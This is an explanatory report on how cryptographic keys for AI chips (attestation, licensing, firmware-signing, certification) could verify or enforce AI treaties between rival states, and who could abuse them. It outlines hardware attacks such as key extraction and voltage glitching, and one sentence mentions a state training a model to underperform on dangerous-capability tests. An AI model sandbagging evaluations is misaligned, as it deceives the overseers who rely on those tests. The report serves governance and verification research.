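# Signing-only keys and enforcement keys for AI chips when a rival state holds them

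## Three kinds of key and who holds them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. The largest training runs link many thousands of these chips, and a few companies design and make nearly all of them. Researchers have therefore considered using the chips to check or limit what a state does with AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips.

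Many of the proposals rely on cryptographic keys. Some let a chip sign reports about its own use, and others let an outside authority slow, lock or disable it. A different approach builds one narrow treaty rule into the hardware, which then accepts no later commands. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counted 20 mechanisms in the wider literature, from cloud billing records to off-switches inside the chip, and sorted them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Who holds the keys matters a great deal between rival states, because a key that reassures the state holding it may threaten the state that operates the chips.

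### Signatures, firmware and the root of trust

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a message, the owner's software computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes) and combines the hash with the private key. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the recipient checks the result with the signer's public key and the same hash function. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. Signatures protect authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, according to NIST's *digital signature* glossary entry. They also don't show that a message is true, since a chip with a doctored usage counter can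 still put a valid signature on a wrong number.

A state that has only a rival's public keys can check signatures and do nothing else, because power over the chips comes with the private keys.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions. An operator can change ordinary software freely, but many chips have Secure Boot, which checks firmware at power-on and lets it run only if it is signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes rollback protection, which blocks a return to older firmware by comparing its version number with a value in secure memory.

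The hardware root of trust is the part of the chip where this checking starts, and every later check depends on it. *RTFM* (2024) explains that on connected devices such as household sensors, the manufacturer writes its public key into a protected area during production and keeps the matching private key. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, works similarly. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs its start-up from driver code, experiments and patents. Permanent boot code checks the firmware of a small security processor, that processor checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware, and so on up the chain.

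The starting point can fail. *RTFM* warns that if the manufacturer leaves a debugging interface in place, someone may be able to use it to add new keys. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that an unprotected chip accepts the replacement. This attack needs physical access, which a state has to the chips in its own data centres.

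### Which way authority runs

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each operate 100,000 AI chips and hold keys related to the other's chips. This number is realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer used in training. What A can do to B depends on which way authority runs between the key holder and the chip.

In a signing-only scheme, each of B's chips holds a private key and uses it to sign reports to A on the chip's identity, firmware, location or use. This is called attestation. A checks the signatures. If the reports show that B has broken the treaty, or if B declines to report, A has to respond by other means, most likely by ceasing to comply itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this kind of treaty a verification-based agreement. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues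 (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that such a treaty gives states no coercive power they did not already have.

With an enforcement key, A sends permissions to B's chips. The chips store A's public key and run at full speed, or run certain workloads, only while they have a valid signature from A. The permission is usually an operating licence with an expiry date. The expiry date is essential because B controls everything that reaches its chips and could block a "stop" command. As Petrie and colleagues note, A can therefore reliably switch the chips off only by sending no new licence and letting the old one expire. A ruleset-based agreement goes further and puts the treaty's rules into the chips, which then do not run prohibited workloads. Changing the rules requires the signatures of the member states.

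A fixed-function design takes no new instructions after manufacture. Ansari describes a proposal that comes close, the "Fixed Set", in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of chips and slowly with all others. Frontier training has so far depended on fast links among many chips, so the limit would restrict the size of a run without anyone sending a command. No chip yet has such a treaty limit. A design that takes no commands also can't be repaired. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for permanent fallback rules, because nobody could patch their flaws without the cooperation of the chips' users.

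The same hardware can fill more than one of these roles. Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which puts a security processor and an AI chip together in a sealed enclosure. States could configure it to sign reports only or to enforce rules as well, and the difference lies largely in the firmware. The key that signs firmware therefore matters even under a treaty that requires only reports.

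### Four private keys and what a thief could do with them

The chip's own signing key sits inside the chip. Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each H100 during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip then combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, which signs its reports. The most likely thief is the chip's operator. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who reads out the key and loads it onto another chip, which can then answer location checks from a different place. Each stolen key compromises only one chip's identity, so B would have to extract 100,000 keys to falsify the reports of its whole stock, though it might find a flaw that makes extraction easy. Under the flexHEG proposal, the enclosure wipes the key when it detects tampering.

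A signature from an unknown key doesn't show that it came from a genuine chip, so some authority has to certify that the key belongs to one. Nvidia does this for the H100. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates that runs from the attestation key through the device's identity up to Nvidia's root certificate. The private keys at the top of the chain stay outside the chips. A thief who copied one could certify an invented key and use it in a program that imitates a chip. The program's reports would pass every signature check, and the thief wouldn't have to open a chip to produce them.

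The certifying authority can also revoke certificates. During a check, the verifier queries an Nvidia online service to see whether each certificate is still valid, and a chip whose certificate Nvidia had revoked would fail. The chip would still compute, but it might lose its confidential mode, which encrypts data so that the machine's owner cannot read it. In the systems that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers, the processor releases the keys for that mode only after the certificate chain has been verified. So even a signing-only arrangement can give the certifier some power over customers who require confidential mode.

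Whoever issues operating licences holds the licence-signing key. O'Gara and colleagues place the private half with the licence provider and the public half in chip memory that nobody can modify. Each licence names one device and carries a serial number that stops an operator from reusing it, but a thief with the private key could write new licences for any device. This would free chips from the issuer's control but would not let the thief switch them off, since the rightful issuer could keep sending licences. The issuer could switch chips off, and so could an intruder who took over its issuing system. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such an intruder could use enforcement powers against legitimate AI work.

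The firmware-signing key usually belongs to the manufacturer, and its theft has the widest effects. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), on security modules in cars, describes the normal arrangement, in which a root key authorises intermediate keys that sign the firmware images. Someone who steals these keys can send malicious firmware with a valid signature to an entire fleet. On an AI chip that handles reports and licences in firmware, a forged version could falsify the reports, drop the licence check, or add a lock that the chip never had. The thief would still need to get the firmware installed. Driver updates may provide a way, because Nvidia bundles much of the H100's firmware with its driver releases.

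Nvidia both certifies H100s and signs their firmware, but one company need not do both. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design for the British firm Graphcore's AI chips in which the manufacturer certifies each device and deliberately keeps no copy of the device's unique keys. A firmware authority on the cloud provider's side issues certificates for new firmware versions, and a verifier combines the two certificates. Rival states could divide the roles similarly.

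### Forms of custody

The chip's own signing key should have no outside holder. For the other keys, A and B have to agree on whose signatures count. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for the general case, in which the chip accepts new firmware signed by at least k of the n signers it knows. The chip hashes the firmware and goes through the attached signatures. It skips unknown and repeated signers, and checks the rest against the public keys in its memory. It accepts the firmware once it has counted k valid signers.

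If k equals n, every approver has a veto, and if k is 1, any approver can sign alone. For values of k in between, n − k + 1 approvers can block a signature by refusing. Two states alone can't have a threshold between "all" and "any one", so the table adds a third state, C.

| Whose signature B's chips need | Can A alone withhold it? | Can A alone sign against B's will? | Can B alone sign for its own chips? |
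|---|---|---|---|
| A's alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| All approvers' (A, B and C) | Yes | No | No |
| Any two of the three | No, only with C | No, only with C | No, only with C |
| Any one of the three | No | Yes | Yes |

The best form of custody depends on what the signature does. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence from any one of several governments could be enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This protects B from A, but it also lets B license its own chips indefinitely, so A gains no hold over B. The licence would restrain only companies and states outside the group. The same form of custody is dangerous for firmware, because A could sign a version that cripples B's chips, and B could sign one that leaves out the treaty's rules. For certificates, it would let B vouch for chips that do not exist.

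In the basic arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a small group of major states must unanimously approve any rule change, and their public keys are set when the device is assembled. The paper predicts that major states would insist on a veto, because if a threshold of signatures were enough, the others could combine against one of them, for example to throttle a type of chip that mainly that state uses. But under unanimity, if the current rules expire and one approver refuses to sign new ones, every chip locks, and an approver could threaten this to extract concessions. The paper therefore suggests requiring all approvers to sign a new set of rules, but only a majority, or even a single approver, to extend the old one.

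The counting program is simple, but the institution it needs does not exist. Ansari compares joint approval of training runs to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and rates it speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled who chooses the signatories or what happens when one of them fails to answer. O'Gara and colleagues also leave licensing by several parties for further research.

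### Two tests for every design

One test is what A can verify about B's chips, or prevent them from doing, while the chips are in B's buildings. The other is what harm A could do to B with the keys A holds. Both tests also apply with A and B reversed, since B holds keys relating to A's chips.

Verifying compliance and preventing violations require different hardware protections. Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for verification that an enclosure shows signs of tampering, so that B could not interfere with many devices unnoticed. This deters a state that fears discovery, but not one that has decided to break the treaty openly. To hold such a state to a promise about future use, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could reach the keys or bypass the rules.

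Harm to B includes false reports about its chips, loss of computing power, and firmware that makes the chips behave in ways B did not choose. The severity depends on whether the harm affects one chip or all 100,000, and whether B could notice and undo it. A's good intentions are not enough to protect B, because a thief or disloyal official with access to A's private key could sign anything A could. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because that power concentrates leverage in a way that many states will find unacceptable.

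## What a signing-only key can prove

A signing-only key gives A no power over B's chips, so its value depends on what A can conclude from the signed reports. A single report can prove that a particular chip started up with the agreed firmware. A can also use reports from many chips to put an upper limit on the size of the model B could have trained, but this requires nearly complete records and much more trust in the hardware.

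### One attestation from challenge to verdict

Suppose that A wants to check the firmware on one chip in B's data centre. The exchange has five steps:

1. A's computer, the verifier, sends the chip a long random number that it has never used before. This challenge prevents B from replaying an old report from a time when the chip still ran the agreed firmware.
2. The chip supplies a measurement of its firmware. During start-up, each stage of the boot process hashed the next stage before running it and stored the hash where later software cannot overwrite it.
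3. The chip puts the challenge, the measurement and any usage figures into a report and signs it with its private attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key. It then follows the certificates from this key up to a root key that A accepts, and looks up whether the issuer has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the challenge in the report with the one it sent, and the measurement with a list of approved firmware hashes. The chip passes if everything matches.

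If the check passes, A knows that someone with a certified key signed the report after A chose the random number. A can conclude more only if the hardware kept the key inside the chip and the boot code hashed the firmware that the chip actually ran. A also needs to know what the approved firmware does. If A has the manufacturer's hash but not the source code, a match shows only that the chip loaded the file the manufacturer released. The boot code computes the hash at start-up, so the hash stays the same if an attacker later takes over the running firmware.

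The same method extends to workloads. Petrie and Aarne describe one approach in which keys in the server's main processor and in the AI chip sign a record of the software present at the start, and a session key signs all code and data that arrive later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call such records workload certificates. A certificate could show that B trained a particular model with particular code and data, but B could hide a run by never producing a certificate for it. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might close this gap by allowing only system software that always writes certificates. That software would still have to recognise models and data that B had disguised.

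### The flexHEG processor and its enclosure

In current AI chips, the circuits that sign reports are part of the manufacturer's proprietary design, which a rival state has little reason to trust. In the flexHEG proposal, a separate security processor called the "guarantee processor" would sign the reports instead. Its design would be open source and simple enough for outsiders to examine.

B could feed false readings to a guarantee processor that only monitors traffic from outside the data path. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The interlock can inspect everything that passes without relying on knowledge of the accelerator's inner workings. It also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, which lets the guarantee processor reliably determine which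 chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast chip-to-chip links would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

Watching the traffic does not show whether the accelerator did the calculation B declared, so the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough processing power to double-check one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

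The enclosure protects both processors. A conductive mesh runs through its walls. In one version, sensors measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance and erase the keys when the reading changes. In another, the device derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. This version needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Both versions have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and any opening for air or liquid is a possible way in for an attacker.

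Under a signing-only treaty, a chip that has lost its key can keep computing but can't sign, so A sees that its signatures have stopped.

### Receipts for the computation behind a model

Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors issue a signed receipt for each intermediate result, recording the number of operations that went into it. The final model's receipt then covers all the computation used to produce it.

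Adding up running totals would count some work twice, because chips in a training run constantly send results back and forth. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which does another 1,000 and returns it with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 between them.

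Their solution is to keep a separate count for every contributing chip and send the list along with the data. The receiving interlock compares the list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip. In the example, both lists end up with 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second. Even for a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

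The processors can then add up the list and sign a statement that the model took fewer than, say, 10^24 FLOP. Only this statement has to leave the data centre, so A learns nothing about the model's weights, its design or the exact FLOP count.

B could try to get around the count by training a model to just below the limit, exporting it, and bringing the weights back in as "training data" for a new run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock hash all incoming data, and B would have to get an auditor to vouch for the data or wait before using it. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and the wait three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, but the devices would have to log them so that they didn't build up over time.

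All this supports a claim about a model that B chooses to show. A treaty limit also requires evidence that B has trained no larger model anywhere, so B has to explain what all its chips were doing.

### An account of 10,000 chips

Petrie and colleagues, following Baker's work, call this compute accounting. The receipts for all workloads have to add up to the capacity of the data centre. Suppose that B declares 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds, so the capacity for the month is

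10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

If B's receipts cover 90% of this, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained, as much as the whole data centre can do in three days.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the treaty limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. The paper estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares B's unexplained capacity with the proposed limits.

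| Capacity covered by receipts | Unexplained FLOP in 30 days | Largest run that could fit in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 times the banned level |
| 96.1% | 1.0 × 10^24 | Just at the banned level |
| 99% | 2.6 × 10^23 | Below the ban, but large enough to need approval |
| 99.96% | 1.0 × 10^22 | Just at the monitoring level |

Receipts for 90% of the capacity would therefore not show that B had kept to this treaty. They would be enough if the limit were 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that this is the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

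A has to carry the unexplained amount of computation forward each month instead of starting from zero. With 98% coverage, the monthly gap is 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the banned level. If B can save a partly trained model and continue training it the next month, two such gaps together exceed the limit.

A gap between the work shown on B's receipts and its chips' theoretical capacity does not prove a violation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and rarely reach their rated speed, so receipts for useful work will fall well short of that capacity even if B is honest. The guarantee processors therefore have to certify idle time as well, which Petrie and colleagues consider possible. Otherwise, A has to estimate how efficiently each workload should have run, and B can hide computation in the margin of error.

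B could also pad its accounts by overstating the work behind a permitted model. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning random segments of a declared workload on trusted computers, and using power meters to find chips that draw more electricity than the declared work needs. A does not have to check every record. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). This holds whatever the total number of records, but it assumes that a check always recognises a false one.

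The original counts also need a source. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis against an adversary because their designers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them. A purpose-built, tamper-resistant meter still needs research and development.

### How far away the chip can be

Compute accounting requires A to know that the declared chips are still where B declared them. A signing key allows a simple check based on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge and measures the time until the signed answer arrives. Nothing travels faster than about 300,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away:

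300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

The true distance is probably much shorter. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of signing time adds 150 km to the bound. A should still use the vacuum speed in the calculation, because B might have a faster connection than A assumes.

To make a distant chip look close, B would have to extract its key and use it to answer from somewhere nearer, because delaying or forwarding messages only adds time. But B can easily make a nearby chip look distant by delaying the answer. The check can therefore show that a chip is inside an area, but never that it is outside one.

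A circle with a radius of 1,500 km covers about 7 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Australia. Using several landmarks would narrow this to the area where their circles overlap. Petrie and colleagues expect country-level precision in most cases, which could reveal that B had shipped chips abroad but not that it had moved them to a military site in the next province. A landmark close to the chips could locate them much more precisely. The chip could keep its location private by measuring its own distance from the landmark and signing only a statement that it is within the permitted area.

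### Refusal, missing chips and intent

B can stop reporting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges this and therefore calls for a registry of who controls which devices, so that other states know whom to hold responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal itself as a violation and presume that it conceals a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

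A still has to notice a prohibited run before it finishes. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed, or just under three days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. If B reported once a month, it could finish such a run long before its next report was due. Daily reports would give A some warning, though even a day might be too long with 100,000 chips.

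Chips will also often go silent briefly for innocent reasons. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If A treated every silent chip as a breach, it would accuse B several times a day, but if it accepted every explanation, B could remove chips a few at a time and report them as broken. The treaty would need to limit how many chips may be silent at once and include a right to inspect those B reports as failed.

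Chips outside the scheme send no reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but that its catalogue of large data centres accounts for the location of only 15%. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips already in use lack the reporting hardware and would need to be retrofitted or gradually replaced.

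A also cannot read B's intentions from a chip. A run for a model that plans hospital shifts can produce the same receipts as a run of the same size for one that plans cyberattacks. More detailed receipts might show what data B used, or whether it trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. But Petrie and colleagues note that the processors can check a claim automatically only if it has a precise technical definition, and nobody has one for a "safe" model.

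Testing the finished model would come closer to what A wants to know. A flexHEG device could run A's tests on B's model and release only the result, keeping the questions secret from B and the model secret from A. B might still have trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and detecting this remains an open problem.

### When a rival controls certification

Every conclusion so far assumes that the certificates are accurate. If B certifies its own chips, it could remove 1,000 of its 10,000 chips from the scheme and certify programs that imitate them, reporting harmless work. The accounts would still balance, while the removed chips performed up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month in secret.

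If A controls certification, it could harm B by revoking the certificates of 1,000 genuine chips, whose receipts would then no longer count. The same 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would appear as a gap in B's accounts although B had done nothing wrong, and A could use the gap as a pretext for intrusive inspections or for leaving the treaty. B could show the chips to inspectors, but it would need someone other than A to confirm that they were genuine.

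Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state that monitors production publish its own table of the devices' public keys. Anyone could compare the tables, so neither A nor B could add or remove a chip unnoticed.

The tables are only as reliable as the monitoring behind them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that representatives of each bloc work at the factories, that devices go to customers at random, and that experts take apart about one in every 1,000. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and the experts would still have to find the flaw in it. With only 100 compromised devices, the chance of sampling one would be less than 10%.

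The same paper describes a design with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs have to match. Neither bloc could then forge a report through a backdoor in its own processor. But the device would lock down when the outputs differed, so either bloc could sabotage it by making its own processor cause a mismatch. A signing-only treaty would have to replace the lockdown with an alarm so that neither bloc could disable chips this way.

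### Secrets inside a valid signature

B's reports can also leak information. Some leaks are easy to see, such as a detailed log that reveals how B trains its models, and B can prevent these by releasing only summary statements. A signature can also carry a message that B cannot see.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered through a problem in nuclear arms control that signatures can hide information. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has a vast number of valid signatures. Whoever builds the signing device can make it choose among them according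 to a secret code, and the signatures will still pass ordinary checks. Ten hidden bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos. Simmons described such "subliminal channels" in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984).

The same trick would work on AI chips if A had supplied the signing processors, but it would mainly threaten short secrets. If each of B's 10,000 chips sent a report every hour with ten hidden bits, A would receive about 300 kilobytes of B's secrets a day. At that rate, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 6,000 years to steal. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 26 reports from a single chip, and A might be able to use it to read data intercepted elsewhere.

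B could insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. The device could still hide information in the timing of its reports or in fields it may fill in freely. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the edge of a data centre to address these channels. It hashes all data entering or leaving and sends A only the hashes. A can later ask B to produce the data behind any hash so that it can be checked in a secure facility. A passive optical splitter gives B a copy of everything sent to A. Because each piece of data has only one correct hash, B can recalculate it and confirm that the message contains nothing else. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages.

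Some fields in internet traffic must be unpredictable for security. A and B would generate random numbers for these fields together, using a coin-flip protocol. In the usual form, each side commits to a secret number and then reveals it, and the combination is random as long as at least one side chose honestly.

In this design, the two states never have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary hasn't sabotaged a chip. The gateway has a narrower purpose than flexHEG, though. It makes it hard for B to send the results of a secret workload out through the monitored cables, but it doesn't stop B from running the workload. It also relies on physical monitoring to make sure there are no other cables.

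### What a protocol proof leaves out

Cryptographers can prove, for example, that an attestation protocol prevents B from forging a report without the private key or passing off an old report as new. These proofs assume, above all, that the key stays secret and the chip measures its firmware correctly. B has physical access to the chips and could undermine both assumptions. Cryptographers cannot determine from the protocol's messages how likely an attack is to succeed or what it would cost.

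Petrie and Aarne believe that state attackers can probably defeat the best hardware enclosures now available, although they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. In their threat model for treaties, a state may assign hundreds of people to an attack. It may also have helped design the device and left a weakness in it, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself after production. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

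For verification, though, signs of tampering can be enough. Ansari compares this standard to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. To hide 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month, B would have to tamper with about 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. Inspectors who picked 30 chips at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one tampered chip. Experiments on real enclosures are needed to find out whether they would recognise the tampering.

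## What an enforcement key can stop, and what its holder could do with it

Signed reports let A discover a violation, but B's chips keep running while A decides how to respond. With an enforcement key, A can stop the chips. An early design from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a research institute in Washington, would put a hardened security module in every high-performance AI chip. The module would block any chip with out-of-date firmware and, where the rules require an operating licence, any chip without a current one. Later designs differ mainly in how hard the block is to remove and in whether the hardware checks what kind of work the chip is doing.

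### Licences for a fixed amount of work

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, described offline licensing, in which each licence allows a chip a certain amount of computation. According to Ansari, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has used a similar method, selling licences that unlock extra functions in some of its server processors.

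O’Gara and colleagues divide the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count operations, clock cycles, energy or the data moving through memory. The throttle could slow the whole chip or only one function, such as memory transfers. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), by James Petrie, a co-author of the flexHEG papers, uses clock cycles, which every AI chip can already count. The chip goes through four steps:

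1. After secure boot has checked the firmware, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and the device number, and makes sure that the licence has a higher serial number than any it has used before.
3. It counts clock cycles as it works. Comparing several of the chip's internal clocks could reveal tampering with the count.
4. When the count exceeds the allowance, the chip looks for another licence and halts if it finds none.

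Licences can arrive by any channel, even on a storage device carried into the building, so B can keep its chips off the internet.

The size of each licence determines how much B can compute before A can react. If B has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, licences for a week at full speed would allow 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total, six times the limit per training run that Scher and colleagues proposed (10^24 FLOP). Licences for a day would allow 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the limit. Smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, and every renewal gives A another chance to refuse.

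Even a refusal doesn't fully stop a large stock of chips. At 1% of normal speed, 10,000 chips would take 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 100,000 chips working together would take less than 12 days. RAND's throttle would severely slow a frontier training run, but it could not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP on its own.

A meter doesn't show what a model is for, so A has to decide from other evidence whether to renew a licence. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that a national regulator or treaty body could issue licences. The issuer might approve renewals automatically in normal times and refuse them if a chip moved to a prohibited country or came under the control of a banned organisation. They expect manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips by firmware update within a year, but rate the firmware version's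 resistance to tampering as low.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

A firmware lock has few points of failure, and B's engineers could concentrate on those. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore moves the lock into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Each small "security block" performs a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works independently of the others:

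1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and B passes it on to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

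The circuit for checking signatures takes up most of the space. It needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie puts the whole block at about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the chip.

To use the chip without permission, B would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. B could try to bypass a signature check with a laser pulse or voltage change, but would have to succeed thousands of times. Focused ion beams can edit a chip's wiring, but the features of advanced chips are smaller than most of these tools can resolve. The main design also stores no secret on the chip that B could steal. Ansari sees a weakness in that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. The flexHEG enclosure is easier to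 harden, but it has a single point of failure.

The main attacker in Petrie's analysis is a secret non-state project with a billion dollars. A state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds would be harder to stop, because it may have helped design or make them, or may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie suggests mixing blocks that use different signature methods with some that use no cryptography, so that finding one weakness would not unlock the whole chip.

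The features that make the lock strong also make B more dependent on the authoriser. With the firmware design, B could store several licences for a crisis. In the main version of the embedded design, every allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, and each licence must match a new random number. After a power cut, B's chips could not resume work until the authoriser had signed again. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but a restart would erase whatever remained of the allowance.

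The authoriser would also have to automate its decisions. If B had 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and each block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. An intruder or a disloyal official could interrupt this system.

Destroying the authoriser's private key would do more lasting damage. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Backups wouldn't help B if A deliberately destroyed every copy, and nobody can switch existing chips to a new key because the public key is part of the circuit. Petrie aims to prevent anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use, but doesn't specify who decides what is legitimate.

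### Rules that approvers change by signature

Under a flexHEG ruleset, the guarantee processor checks the workload directly. The chips might block training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. A run that broke this rule would fail on B's own hardware, so A would not have to notice the violation and withhold a licence.

Approvers change the rules by signing new firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of signatures required could depend on the change. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. Approvers could then lower a FLOP limit more easily than they could add a new kind of restriction.

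Each version also has an expiry date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives three months as an example, and perhaps one month for the earliest versions so that approvers could fix bugs quickly. The device contains a clock and locks if the version expires before it is replaced or extended. If updates were voluntary, B could keep the old rules. It could also wait until A had irreversibly installed a stricter version, and then be the only state still able to do what that version prohibits.

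A chip can't determine what people will do with the result of a computation. According to the paper, the likely approach is therefore to have chips block some kinds of training outright and to require states to share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

### Missing chips, fast violations and sudden exit

An enforcement key lets A act on chips it cannot find. Suppose B reports 1,000 of its 10,000 chips as lost in transit. Under a signing-only treaty, A would see only that those chips had stopped reporting, although they might be running in a secret data centre. If the chips needed licences from A, A could refuse to renew the licences, and the chips would slow down or stop wherever they were. The same applies to smuggled chips. O'Gara and colleagues list exports to countries with a high risk of theft or resale as a use for licensing.

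If B's own government issues the licences, A needs proof that it has issued none for the missing chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could prove this to one another. This is difficult because B could have signed a licence that A has never seen. Petrie and Aarne think the proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. If B kept even one hidden copy of the key, the proof would fail.

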